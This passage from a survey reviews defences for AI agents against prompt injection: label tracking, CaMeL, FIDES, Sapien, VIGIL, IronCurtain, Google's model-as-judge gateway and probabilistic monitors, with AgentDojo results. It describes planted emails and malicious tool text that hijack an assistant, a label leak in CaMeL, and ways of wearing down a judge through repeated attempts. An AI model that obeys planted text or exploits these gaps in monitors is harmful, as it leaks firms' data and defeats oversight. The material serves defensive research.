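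Costa and colleagues accept this limitation and prove a weaker property called explicit secrecy. They consider full non-interference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had used a tool that might read secrets. Explicit secrecy requires that the steps the agent actually performed, if applied to two data stores that differ only in their secrets, leave the same public data in both. It doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of steps, their timing or the length of its messages. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) defines a separate requirement for leaks of this kind, under which the existence of a further event must reveal nothing more about the secrets.

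### Why everything gets the strictest label

In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow each variable separately. With a language model, any part of the context may affect any word of the reply, so a cautious tracker gives the reply the join of all the labels in the context, much as FORGE links each reply to every earlier message. The reply then becomes part of the context, so the labels can become stricter but never looser, which is known as label creep.

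Once the office assistant reads a supplier's email, all its later proposals are untrusted, including the payment the user asked for. Labelling parts of the context separately is difficult. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that token boundaries don't show which stretches of text should share a label.

### Invariant Labs' analyser

An early system for agents, Invariant Labs' security analyser, avoided labels and used the order of events instead. A rule describes a forbidden pattern of messages, tool calls and tool outputs, and the analyser searches the trace for events that match it. In a simplified version of its language, R1 might be:

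```
raise "price list may leave the firm" if:
    (out: ToolOutput) -> (call: ToolCall)
    is_price_list(out)
    is_external_email(call)
```

The arrow means only that the call comes after the output, whether or not the call uses that output. The analyser would therefore catch a paraphrased price list, but it would also block the thank-you note, as would Schneider's automaton that forbids sending after reading. When it finds a match, the analyser can return the error to the agent or ask a person to confirm the action.

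The accompanying paper, *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, promises that an action the analyser marks as safe violates none of the rules. This assumes that the rules cover the dangerous patterns and that their conditions are accurate. Some conditions use detectors for personal data, secrets or unsafe code, and these detectors can miss cases. Invariant Labs supported its case with the Slack leak and example rules but gave no AgentDojo results.

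### The AgentDojo benchmark

Researchers have compared the later systems mainly on *AgentDojo* (2024), which simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and a Slack channel. It originally had 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, each combining a user task with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The attacker's instructions are placed where untrusted text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), ordinary code then checks the simulated environment for outcomes such as a money transfer or a sent email, so no language model has to judge the result.

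AgentDojo gives a system one score for the user tasks it completes and another for the attacks that succeed. AgentDojo describes its original attacks as relatively simple, so a result of zero successful attacks doesn't show how a system would fare against an attacker who had studied that system.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, released in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. It builds on a design with two models that Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and returns only values. For the office task, the plan might be:

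```
emails  = read_emails("suppliers", today)
summary = quarantined_llm("Summarise these", emails)
account = quarantined_llm("Find the invoice's account number", emails)
pay(account, 480)
show_user(summary)
```

The planted email reaches only the quarantined model. It can distort the summary, but it can't make the assistant send the price list, because the plan has no step that opens the list or sends an email.

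Even with the models separated, the attacker can still change the value of `account`. Willison (2025) acknowledges this flaw in the original design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. CaMeL therefore attaches "capabilities" to each value, a record of its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a Python function checks the arguments and their capabilities to determine whether the call is allowed. Since `account` comes from an email, the function can deny the payment or have the user confirm it.

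CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan and that every tool call satisfies its policy function. It assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that someone has written suitable policies. Willison worries about the second assumption because users may find policies hard to understand and may approve requests without thinking if they see too many.

The planner also needs to know the format of each tool's output in advance, because it writes the code that processes the output before seeing any of it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adds these formats to AgentDojo's tool descriptions, but describes this as a modest, one-time job. A more basic limit, noted in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), is that CaMeL can't plan a task whose steps are in untrusted data, such as "do everything on the to-do list in this email".

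Because the plan is fixed early, it can also be checked before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate a CaMeL plan into a finite-state machine and check all its possible paths against requirements such as "every ticket that is opened is eventually closed", which has the same form as R3. In the plan above, this check would find that no ledger entry follows the payment and send the plan back for repair. A verified plan may still fail when it runs, for instance if the ledger is down.

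#### Leaks through CaMeL's labels

CaMeL has no proof that its labels cover every flow of data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a gap with a classic example from the 1970s. Adapted to the price list, it looks like this:

```
above = True
flag  = True
if list_price > 100: flag = False
if flag: above = False
if above: send_email(supplier, "Thanks")
```

If the price is over €100, `flag` becomes false and confidential. The fourth line doesn't change `above`, which stays true and public, so the assistant sends the email. If the price is €100 or less, `flag` stays true and public, `above` becomes false, and the assistant sends nothing. Either way, the supplier learns whether the price is over €100, yet `above` never gets a confidential label. CaMeL misses the leak because it updates a variable's label only on the branch that runs.

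A second leak comes from CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the part of the program that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time. An attacker would struggle to get the privileged model to write code that does this, since the model sees only the user's request. But CaMeL's protection of secrets then depends partly on the planner, which the enforcement phase of a vigilant agent shouldn't have to trust.

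Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents that closes these gaps. For example, it stops a run if a secret would determine whether a message enters a public conversation. They proved a form of non-interference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, and checked the proof by computer. The theorem still allows a secret to affect whether a run finishes.

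#### CaMeL on AgentDojo

Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, running each of the 16 tasks three times. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of them without its policy checks and 37.5% with them. With the checks on, it blocked the attack in every attacked run that finished, but some runs did not finish. They cite a similar result for the Slack tasks, where CaMeL completed 7 of 21 with its policies enabled.

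The labels account for only some of the blocked attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needs a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so fixing the plan in advance is generally enough to block it. Only the other 47 test the policy checks. Fixing the plan unexpectedly failed in one case, where the user asked CaMeL to follow the instructions in a file. The planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents determined the actions, and an attack succeeded when the policy checks were off.

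### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. It keeps a label for the planner's context. When a tool returns data with a stricter label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For the office task, the steps might be:

1. The planner calls `read_emails`. The senders and dates appear as text if they are trusted, but the bodies become variables such as `#body_1`.
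2. The planner has an isolated model summarise the bodies. The summary goes into another variable, labelled untrusted.
3. The planner looks up the supplier's account in the firm's records and proposes the €480 payment. Its context is still trusted, so the payment passes.
4. FIDES shows the summary to the user. The planner never reads the planted instruction.

If the planner needs to know what a variable contains, it can open the variable, but this gives its whole context the variable's label. Alternatively, it can have the isolated model answer a restricted question, such as "Does this email request a meeting?" A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of the attacker's influence, and a choice from *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits. FIDES can include the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted "yes" while rejecting untrusted free text.

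FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy and any safety property its policy engine checks. The proof treats the model as deterministic. FIDES also assumes that the user's messages, the planner's model and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that the data are labelled correctly. For the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A firm would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

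With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without label checks. FIDES reduced this to 21 with its checks turned off, because the planner could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside. With the checks on, none succeeded. AgentDojo itself counted three, but on inspection Costa and colleagues found no real violations among them. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack:

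| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, label checks | FIDES, label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables recovers some of the tasks that label creep would block, except in travel, where the policy already allows many tools to run in an untrusted context. The main obstacle in the travel tasks was GPT-4o's difficulty with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of them.

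Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to comparing such figures with those of an unprotected agent. In practice, many agents ask a person to approve every consequential action, so the fair comparison is how many tasks each agent can complete without asking. With the model o3-mini, the basic agent completed 24.3% of tasks without asking, the basic agent with label checks 35.5%, and FIDES 50.1%. By this measure, the checks save work, because the agent has to ask only about actions the checks can't clear.

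### Relaxing the labels

Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, adds two features to FIDES. It tells the planner about the labels and policies so that the planner can avoid opening variables unnecessarily, which raised the share of tasks completed without approval to 59.1%. It also lets the user endorse data, changing its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user overlooks an instruction planted in the email, the trusted-action rule no longer stops the assistant from following that instruction.

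Garby and colleagues let the planner write endorsements into its code before it sees any untrusted data. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't distinguish the genuine bill from the forged one because both come from the same file. Without endorsement, the agent blocks both payments.

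Relabelling secret data as public is called declassification. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) keeps protected data outside the agent and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary, which deliberately reveals some of the content. With GPT-4o mini, this reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 31.48% to 0.64%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 70.10% to 60.82%. The summary can include up to 512 characters of a text field, so the firm has to decide which fields are safe to release.

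*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for an agent to process confidential data without reading it. The agent writes code in the programming language Scala, and the data arrive in a sealed container. The compiler rejects any operation on the contents that has side effects, such as sending a message or writing a file, and the results of permitted operations stay sealed. The agent could compare two versions of the price list this way, but a program that emailed the result to a supplier would not compile.

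Other researchers try to work out which inputs affected a reply, so that only those inputs add their labels. *Sightline* (2026) did this with a small model, Qwen3-8B, and removed half of the label creep on AgentDojo, with a miss rate of 3.9%. Each miss removes a label that should have stayed, so the guarantee now depends on a statistical estimate. Costa and colleagues describe a safer variant by Siddiqui and others, which selects the relevant messages and then generates the reply again from those alone. The excluded messages can't affect the wording of the new reply, though they may have influenced the selection.

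Dividing the work among several agents also limits the spread of labels, since an agent that never sees the price list doesn't acquire its label. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of tasks to measure this effect in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly instead of through intermediaries, and when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. Adding agents also reduced the spread, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Even when agents had exactly the connections a task required, some later steps acquired the secret label, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a way to declassify data.

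## Applying rules stated in plain language

Labels can keep the price list inside the firm only if someone has first decided what to label. R1 doesn't specify whether a discount offered to one supplier is confidential, or whether a contractor's mailbox counts as outside the firm. People settle such questions case by case, but a program needs a defined test for each word. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that formal policy languages can't capture how the meaning of words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depends on context.

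A firm can have a language model translate the rule into a formal policy, which ordinary code then enforces, or have one judge each proposed action against the rule as written. With translation, the model's mistakes are in a fixed text that people can inspect and test. Judging each action lets the model take account of much more, but it can make a new mistake every time.

### Policies generated from the user's request

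Some limits on an agent depend on what the user asked for. An agent should send money if the user asked it to refund someone, but not if the user asked it to summarize the inbox. A fixed policy has to allow the transfer in both cases or in neither. A contextual policy avoids this problem because a language model writes it for each request. A monitor then enforces the policy on every tool call for that task.

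In *Sapien*, the model that writes the policy normally receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a planted email can't influence the rules, but the model may still misinterpret the request. Progent's drafting model also receives tool results.

The simplest contextual policy is a list of permitted tools. For the office task, it might contain the tools for reading email, looking up suppliers and making payments. This list would stop the price list from leaving by email, but a hijacked assistant could still pay any amount to anyone. Sapien's policies also restrict the order of calls and their arguments. If the user asks for a summary of the morning's emails and the payment of a €480 invoice from a supplier called Brandt, the policy might be:

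```
read_emails* || ( find_supplier(name="Brandt")@rec
                  . pay(account=PREDICATE(on_file), amount=480) )

def on_file(account):
    return account == rec.result["account"]
```

The star allows any number of repetitions, the dot means "then", and `||` lets the assistant switch between the two jobs. `@rec` stores the supplier's record, and the Python function compares the proposed account number with the one in that record. The policy therefore allows one payment, for the exact amount, to the account the firm has on file. It has no step that opens the price list, so the planted instruction fails at its first call. The policy covers only this task, so the firm still needs R2 to add up payments across tasks.

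Two parts of a policy can permit the same call. If the user asks the agent to forward an invoice and to answer a colleague's question, the first search of the inbox could be part of either task. Sapien tracks both interpretations, each with its own stored values, and drops one when a later call fits only the other. It denies a call that fits neither.

Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", leave the details to a document, so CaMeL can't plan them in advance. Sapien leaves a gap in its policy for these requests. Once the agent has fetched the list, Sapien passes the text to the policy-writing model as if the user had typed it, and fills the gap with the resulting rules. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore influence the policy, although they could also just add a malicious task.

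A policy can use a language model to answer yes-or-no questions that code can't, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a particular file. The model receives only the email and the file. If an attacker fools the model, the policy's other conditions still apply, so the email can go only to the permitted recipient.

#### How many attacks the generated policies rule out

Sapien's developers wanted to measure the policies separately from the agent's own resistance to manipulation. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and could fool every model-based check, and then looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They used AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with more than 600 tools. Toolathlon has no attacks of its own, so the developers wrote some that misuse the tools and data each task needs. The table shows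 the share of attacks that the policies ruled out:

| Test | Attacks | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

A list of allowed tools works well on AgentDojo because many of its attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. It works badly when the attack and the task use the same tools. In those cases, Sapien's conditions on arguments roughly double the protection.

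More than 80% of the attacks that remained possible on each benchmark depended on the meaning of some text. In one Toolathlon attack, the agent has to compile interview feedback into a file, and the attacker wants it to change a rejection to a "strong hire". The policy can specify the file's name but can't determine which verdict is right. Other attacks succeeded because the policy was looser than necessary. For example, one policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not who could receive the money.

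Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with the policies than without them. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks, depending on the model. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. Some failures came from wrong guesses about data the policy-writing model hadn't seen. For example, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database had "London Luxury".

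The delay is a bigger drawback. An average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 seconds without a policy, mainly because writing the policy takes time. Vague requests are also a problem because they produce broad policies. If the user says "handle my inbox", almost any email action is within the request.

### Grounding a skill's rules in the record of the run

Agents increasingly use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools, often from other companies. A skill's documentation contains rules in ordinary prose, and usually nothing enforces them. The *VIGIL* paper on checking skills turns these rules into formulas about the agent's recorded actions.

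Suppose a payment skill's instructions require the agent to verify an account number before paying into it. VIGIL handles the rule in four steps:

1. A trusted collector records each tool call as an event, with an action, named arguments, an output and a note of whether it succeeded.
2. A language model drafts a formal version of the rule, using only actions, argument names and values that appear in the record.
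3. Ordinary code checks the draft against the record and reports any clause it can't match to something there.
4. An SMT solver tests whether the events contradict the rule. If they do, it identifies the call responsible, and VIGIL blocks that call if it hasn't run yet.

The second and third steps ground the rule, which means they tie its words to particular things in the record. Here the draft would be a precedence rule: a payment to account *x* requires an earlier verification of the same *x*. For every event *e* in the trace, the solver then checks that

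pay(*e*) ⇒ some earlier event *e*′ has verify(*e*′) and account(*e*′) = account(*e*).

Without the last condition, the agent could verify one account and pay into another. VIGIL has similar templates for other common rules, such as an outright prohibition or a required response. It can check prohibitions and preconditions before each call, but it checks an open obligation such as R3 only when the run ends.

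The solver decides whether the agent broke the rule, but the model drafts the rule after the run has begun, using a vocabulary that can include file names and tool outputs written by an attacker. The model is therefore more exposed to untrusted text than the one that writes Sapien's policies.

VIGIL's developers tested it on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. They gave the same runs to Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge, which read each whole record and decided for itself:

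| System | Violations caught (of 72) | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The judge missed a third of the violations, even though it was the same model VIGIL used to draft its rules. The violations in this set often depended on the order of events or on whether two steps involved the same file, which a solver can check exactly. On AgentDojo, where a single call is usually enough to identify the attack, the judge did almost as well as VIGIL.

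VIGIL raised one false alarm because the model dropped a word when translating a rule. A skill restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model's formal version left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment. The missed violations had a different cause. In one, a script created an archive without encrypting it and deleted the original file within a single recorded call, so the record contained nothing for the rule to match.

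VIGIL raised false alarms on 8 harmless test runs, or 10% of them. False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where violations would be rarer than in the test, in which nearly half the runs broke a rule. If only one run in 1,000 broke a rule, the same error rates would produce about 100 false alarms for every real violation.

VIGIL's developers also ran it on 216 executions of published skills, with simulated versions of outside programs. It raised 44 alerts, and they confirmed 34 as violations. Some of the faults were in the skills' original prose, so a faithful translation would preserve them. For example, a Cloudflare skill included an example that broke the bundle's own rule about secrets, and NVIDIA's instructions for submitting jobs to a computing cluster set no limit on retries.

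### IronCurtain's compiled constitution

In IronCurtain, an open-source prototype, the user writes a "constitution" in plain English and a language model compiles it into rules before the agent starts work. The security engineer Niels Provos, who developed it, argues in *IronCurtain* that a model shouldn't enforce the rules itself, because it might block a dangerous action one day and approve the same action the next.

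One example constitution lets the agent perform all local operations in Git, a program for tracking changes to files, but requires the user's approval for every other Git operation. The compiled policy lists the commands in each group. For example, it allows `git_status` and `git_commit` but requires approval for `git_push`, which uploads changes to another computer. A user who knows Git can read the list and notice a command in the wrong group.

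Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* describes how the compiler works. One model translates the constitution into rules using a library of verified building blocks. The system then generates test cases to expose gaps and contradictions, checks the rules against the original intent, and has a judge refine them repeatedly. During a run, the system first applies fixed rules that protect the constitution and the logs from the agent and reject unknown tools. It then evaluates each argument of a call separately against the compiled rules and applies the strictest result.

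An example rule on IronCurtain's website is closer to R1. It lets the agent email the user's contacts freely but requires it to ask before writing to anyone else. This rule is easier to translate than R1 because a program can look up an address in a contact list. It would hold the email to the attacker until the user approved it. But the assistant could send the price list to any supplier among the contacts, because the rule doesn't cover confidential data.

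To be asked fewer questions, the user can turn on an automatic approver, a language model that decides whether the user's own words already authorize the action. For example, "Push my changes to origin" authorizes a push, but "go ahead" doesn't. The approver sees only the user's message and a cleaned description of the action, so planted text has little chance of influencing it. Provos acknowledges that it may still approve something wrongly, and his announcement includes no figures on how often its approvals or the compiled rules are correct.

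### Why translation is the weak link

Sapien, VIGIL and IronCurtain do most of their enforcement in ordinary code. However, the proof of soundness applies to the policy the model wrote, which may differ from the rule the firm intended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that existing systems typically leave translating the rule into a policy to a model call that nobody validates, so the code may precisely enforce the wrong policy.

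The paper proposes "mutual entailment" as the standard for a correct translation. Let N be the rule in natural language and P the formal policy. In every situation the agent can reach, and for every action *a*, the two must agree:

N permits *a* ⇔ P permits *a*.

The price list may leak if P permits something that N forbids, and the assistant refuses legitimate work if P forbids something that N permits.

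No program can test this condition directly, because N is ambiguous and any program that interprets it may interpret it wrongly. Having a second model check the first, as IronCurtain does, may catch mistakes but doesn't prove that none remain. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore sets out three research problems:

- Grounding: N and P need a shared set of defined terms. For R1, someone must specify which data are confidential, which addresses belong to the firm and which actions send data out.
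- Checkability: researchers need to find out whether restricting the form of N and P, for instance with templates for rules, makes the comparison reliable enough to give a meaningful guarantee.
- Synthesis: the translator should come with a limit on how far P can differ from N, and should be able to refine P as the task develops.

VIGIL's grounding step and rule templates address parts of the first two problems. But linking "pay" to a recorded action is much easier than defining "confidential". A test with three misses and eight false alarms also doesn't establish a limit on the errors to expect with a new skill.

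Even an imperfect translation has advantages over a judge. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that people can explain a decision by pointing to a rule and can analyse the policy without waiting for an attack. If they tighten it by removing permissions, everything it already blocked stays blocked. Arguments in the planted email also have no effect on a compiled rule. But a gap in the policy stays open until someone fixes it, and an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Translation works well for R2, where the words correspond closely to amounts and dates, but poorly for the content side of R1, because no list of forbidden phrases covers every way of revealing a price.

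### Google's semantic governance policies

*Semantic governance overview* describes a Google Cloud service in which an administrator writes a rule in ordinary English and a language model applies it to each tool call as written, with no translation step. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the feature was in preview in November 2026.

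A gateway outside the agent intercepts each response from the agent's model. It sends any proposed tool call to the judge, along with the user's request, the conversation, the list of tools and the firm's rules. The judge checks whether the call matches what the user wanted and whether it complies with the rules. If either check fails, the gateway removes the call and returns a refusal with an explanation. The first check works even if the firm has written no rules, and an administrator can turn it off.

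Pogorelec describes Google's example of a finance agent with a single rule, that unreleased results may go only to company addresses until the earnings announcement. The judge allows an email to the controller and denies one to an outside investor. In a third case, a planning document contains a hidden instruction to delete the drafts in a folder called Forecasts. The rule doesn't cover deletion, but the judge denies the call because the user never asked for it.

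The firm could give this service R1 as written. A capable judge might recognise the price list in a paraphrase, and might work out that a discount reveals a confidential price, even if nobody had listed these cases. The same judge would be a poor choice for R2, because it would have to do the arithmetic correctly each time and might not see payments from other conversations. Google Cloud recommends using semantic policies in addition to access controls and rate limits.

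Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer whom Pogorelec quotes, warns that the verdicts are probabilistic and may vary, and advises customers to test their rules in a mode that blocks nothing before enforcing them. Facts such as the date of the earnings announcement must be in the agent's instructions, because the judge bases its verdict on the material it is given. The service also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece, so a firm that allowed streaming would leave a way around the check.

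A more general objection is that the conversation the judge reads may include the attacker's text, such as the planted email, and the attacker can address the judge as well as the agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls a model in this role an unpredictable reference monitor. Nobody has precisely specified what it should allow after each possible history, so nobody can prove that it behaves correctly. The paper also cites attacks that get past both an agent's model and its guard, even though the attacker developed the attack on each separately.

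### Checking candidate plans before committing to one

The *VIGIL* that defends agents against malicious tools also uses a model as a judge, but gives it more structure. It focuses on text that comes from the tools. A tool's description may claim that company rules require the agent to call it first, or an error message may instruct the agent to "recover" by using the attacker's tool. An agent has good reason to read such text, since it needs descriptions to choose tools and error messages to correct its mistakes.

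The system works in five stages:

1. A model turns the user's request into an outline of the task and a set of constraints. For a travel booking, one constraint might allow payments to merchants but not to private individuals.
2. A second component rewrites tool descriptions and messages as neutral statements, removing commands and false urgency.
3. The agent proposes several possible sequences of actions without carrying them out.
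4. A verifier, also a language model, checks whether a sequence meets the constraints and whether the user's request requires it. If either answer is no, the agent backs up and tries another.
5. The system stores approved sequences so that it can reuse them.

Stage 1 resembles Sapien's policy generation because the constraints come only from the user's request. But a model applies the constraints, so the final decision is still a judgement.

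The developers tested the system on 959 attacks through tools and 949 AgentDojo attacks through ordinary data. They compared it with an agent that had no defence and with CaMeL, the DeepMind system that fixes its plan before reading any data. A task counts as completed under attack only if the attack also fails. These are the results with Qwen3-max:

| Measure | No defence | CaMeL | VIGIL |
|---|---|---|---|
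| Tool attacks: tasks completed | 15.95% | 11.68% | 27.53% |
| Tool attacks: successful attacks | 73.83% | 25.34% | 8.13% |
| Data attacks: tasks completed | 39.52% | 24.87% | 40.57% |
| Data attacks: successful attacks | 38.88% | 0.00% | 0.32% |
| No attack: tasks completed | 79.59% | 46.79% | 74.49% |

VIGIL does clearly better than CaMeL against malicious tools. CaMeL's planner reads the tool descriptions, so false instructions there can get into the plan. Its plan is also fixed, so it can't recover when a tool returns a fake error. Against planted data, which CaMeL was designed to handle, CaMeL stopped every attack and VIGIL let a few through.

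VIGIL still completed little more than a quarter of the tasks when its tools were malicious. It was weakest against tools advertised as improved versions of genuine ones. These attacks succeeded in 24% of cases, and in 38% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With that model, VIGIL completed only 41% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 65% for the undefended agent. The developers attribute the drop to a cautious verifier.

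Removing VIGIL's verifier raised the success rate of tool attacks with Qwen3-max from 8% to 45%. Removing the stage that explores alternatives barely changed the attack rate, but the agent then completed only 9% of tasks under attack. So the verifier provides much of the security, and the search for alternatives keeps the agent useful after a refusal. VIGIL doesn't change its constraints after deriving them from the request, so it may struggle with tasks whose goals only become clear from the data. Sapien handles such tasks by filling gaps later.

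### What a 1% error rate means over many attempts

A judge's error rate depends heavily on what it judges. Claude Opus 4.6 missed a third of the violations in the skill tests but only about 1% of those in the AgentDojo runs. A 1% miss rate is still a problem if an attacker can keep trying.

Suppose the firm's judge misses 1% of attempts to send the price list, and each attempt is independent of the others. The judge stops one attempt with probability 0.99 and all of 100 attempts with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366. The probability that at least one gets through is therefore

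1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634,

or about 63%. After 69 attempts, the chance is already about even. If the judge missed a third of attempts, as in the skill tests, the chance after only five would be 87%. A single success is enough to leak the prices.

The attempts may not be independent, which can make a leak less likely or more likely. If the assistant proposes the same email 100 times and the judge always gives the same answer to the same text, the chance of a leak stays at 1%. But an attacker who learns which versions fail can improve the next one, and a refusal with an explanation makes this easier. The attacker may also have tested the wording on a copy of the judge. Then even the first attempt could succeed far more often than 1% of the time, and the same wording might work on every firm that uses the judge.

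If each of the 100 attempts has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds can be anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending on how the attempts are related. It reaches 100% only if exactly one attempt succeeds in every possible case.

If two judges each miss 1% of attempts and their errors are independent, both will miss only 0.01%, but two copies of the same model may share blind spots and together do no better than one. Letting either judge refuse an action also adds the second judge's false alarms to the first's.

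### Bounding the risk when checks can err

In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate a limit on the risk without assuming independence. Their monitor uses Datalog rules like FORGE's, but each basic fact has a probability, or a range of probabilities, instead of being true or false.

Rounding each probability to "yes" or "no" before combining them can hide a risk. Suppose an outgoing request depends on two messages, with a 45% and a 25% chance of containing confidential information. A monitor with a 50% threshold would classify both as not confidential. But the chance that at least one is confidential would be about 59% if they were independent, and could be as high as 70%.

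In another of their examples, an agent removes confidential details from file A, combines the result with file B and sends it outside the company. A is sensitive with probability 0.9, B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The outgoing file is sensitive if A is sensitive and the tool fails, or if B is sensitive:

- If the three events are independent, the risk is 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272.
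- In the worst case, the tool fails only on sensitive files, so the first part has probability 0.1. If B is sensitive only when the first part doesn't occur, the total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

A monitor that blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more would allow the file in the first calculation and block it in the second. The two risk estimates are close here, but the gap can grow over a long chain. Suppose the agent runs a redaction tool with a 10% failure rate twice. The combined failure rate is 1% if the two runs fail independently, but it stays at 10% if the tool misses the same detail both times, as it may.

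To find the worst case in general, the method considers every joint distribution of the facts that fits the known probabilities and picks the one with the highest risk. With *n* true-or-false facts there are 2*ⁿ* combinations, too many to check while an agent waits. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore solve an easier problem that keeps track only of single facts and pairs. They prove that its answer is never below the true worst case:

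actual risk ≤ worst-case risk ≤ calculated bound.

If the calculated bound is below the firm's limit, the actual risk is too. However, the monitor may block some acceptable actions.

The researchers tested the method on recorded sequences of shell commands, to which they assigned random probabilities. It caught every action whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit, taking about a fifth of a second on average. A version that assumed independence caught only 60–70% of them. The tests show that the method calculates the bound well, but they don't show what share of real leaks it would prevent. Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. When the researchers specified that the sensitivities of all the files were positively correlated, up to 39% of the actions blocked by a version that assumed independence were within the limit.

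The firm would have to estimate its judge's miss rate from tests, and showing that the rate is low takes many samples. If the judge catches all of 100 sample violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is still almost 3%. It would have to catch all of 299 to bring the bound below 1%.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't cause the checks to fail. This may be reasonable for a tool that processes only trusted files or resists the relevant kinds of manipulation. It is doubtful for a judge that reads an email planted by an attacker, because an error rate measured on ordinary violations doesn't apply to text written to deceive the judge.

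The bound also becomes less useful over a long run, because each attempt adds to it. For a judge that misses 1% of attempts, the bound reaches 100% at the hundredth attempt. If the firm ended the task after five refused emails, the bound for that task would be 5%, provided that the 1% rate also held for the attacker's emails. An exact rule that allowed email only to the firm's own addresses would stop all 100 attempts, but it would also stop every reply to a supplier.

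## Proving that an action's consequences are acceptable

An action can pass every rule when the assistant proposes it and still do harm once it runs. Suppose R2's limit covers the bank's fees as well as the payments, and the bank adds a fee of up to €15 to each transfer. A check that compares only the payment amount with the limit allows a payment of €490. If the fee is €12, the day's total is €502.

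Some designs therefore require evidence about an action's outcome before allowing the action. Either the agent supplies a mathematical proof that the outcome is acceptable, or the enforcement phase computes the possible outcomes.

### Proof-carrying code

In 1997, George Necula proposed proof-carrying code as a way to run programs from untrusted suppliers. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules. The recipient checks the proof with a small program and runs the code only if the proof is valid. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) compares this to a puzzle, whose solution is harder to find than to check. The supplier does the harder work of producing the proof, and the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier, because a faulty proof fails the check no matter who wrote it.

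A proof for the €480 invoice could be very short. The firm has spent nothing today, the payment adds €480, the fee adds at most €15, and 480 + 15 = 495 ≤ 500. No valid proof exists for a €490 payment, because the total could reach €505.

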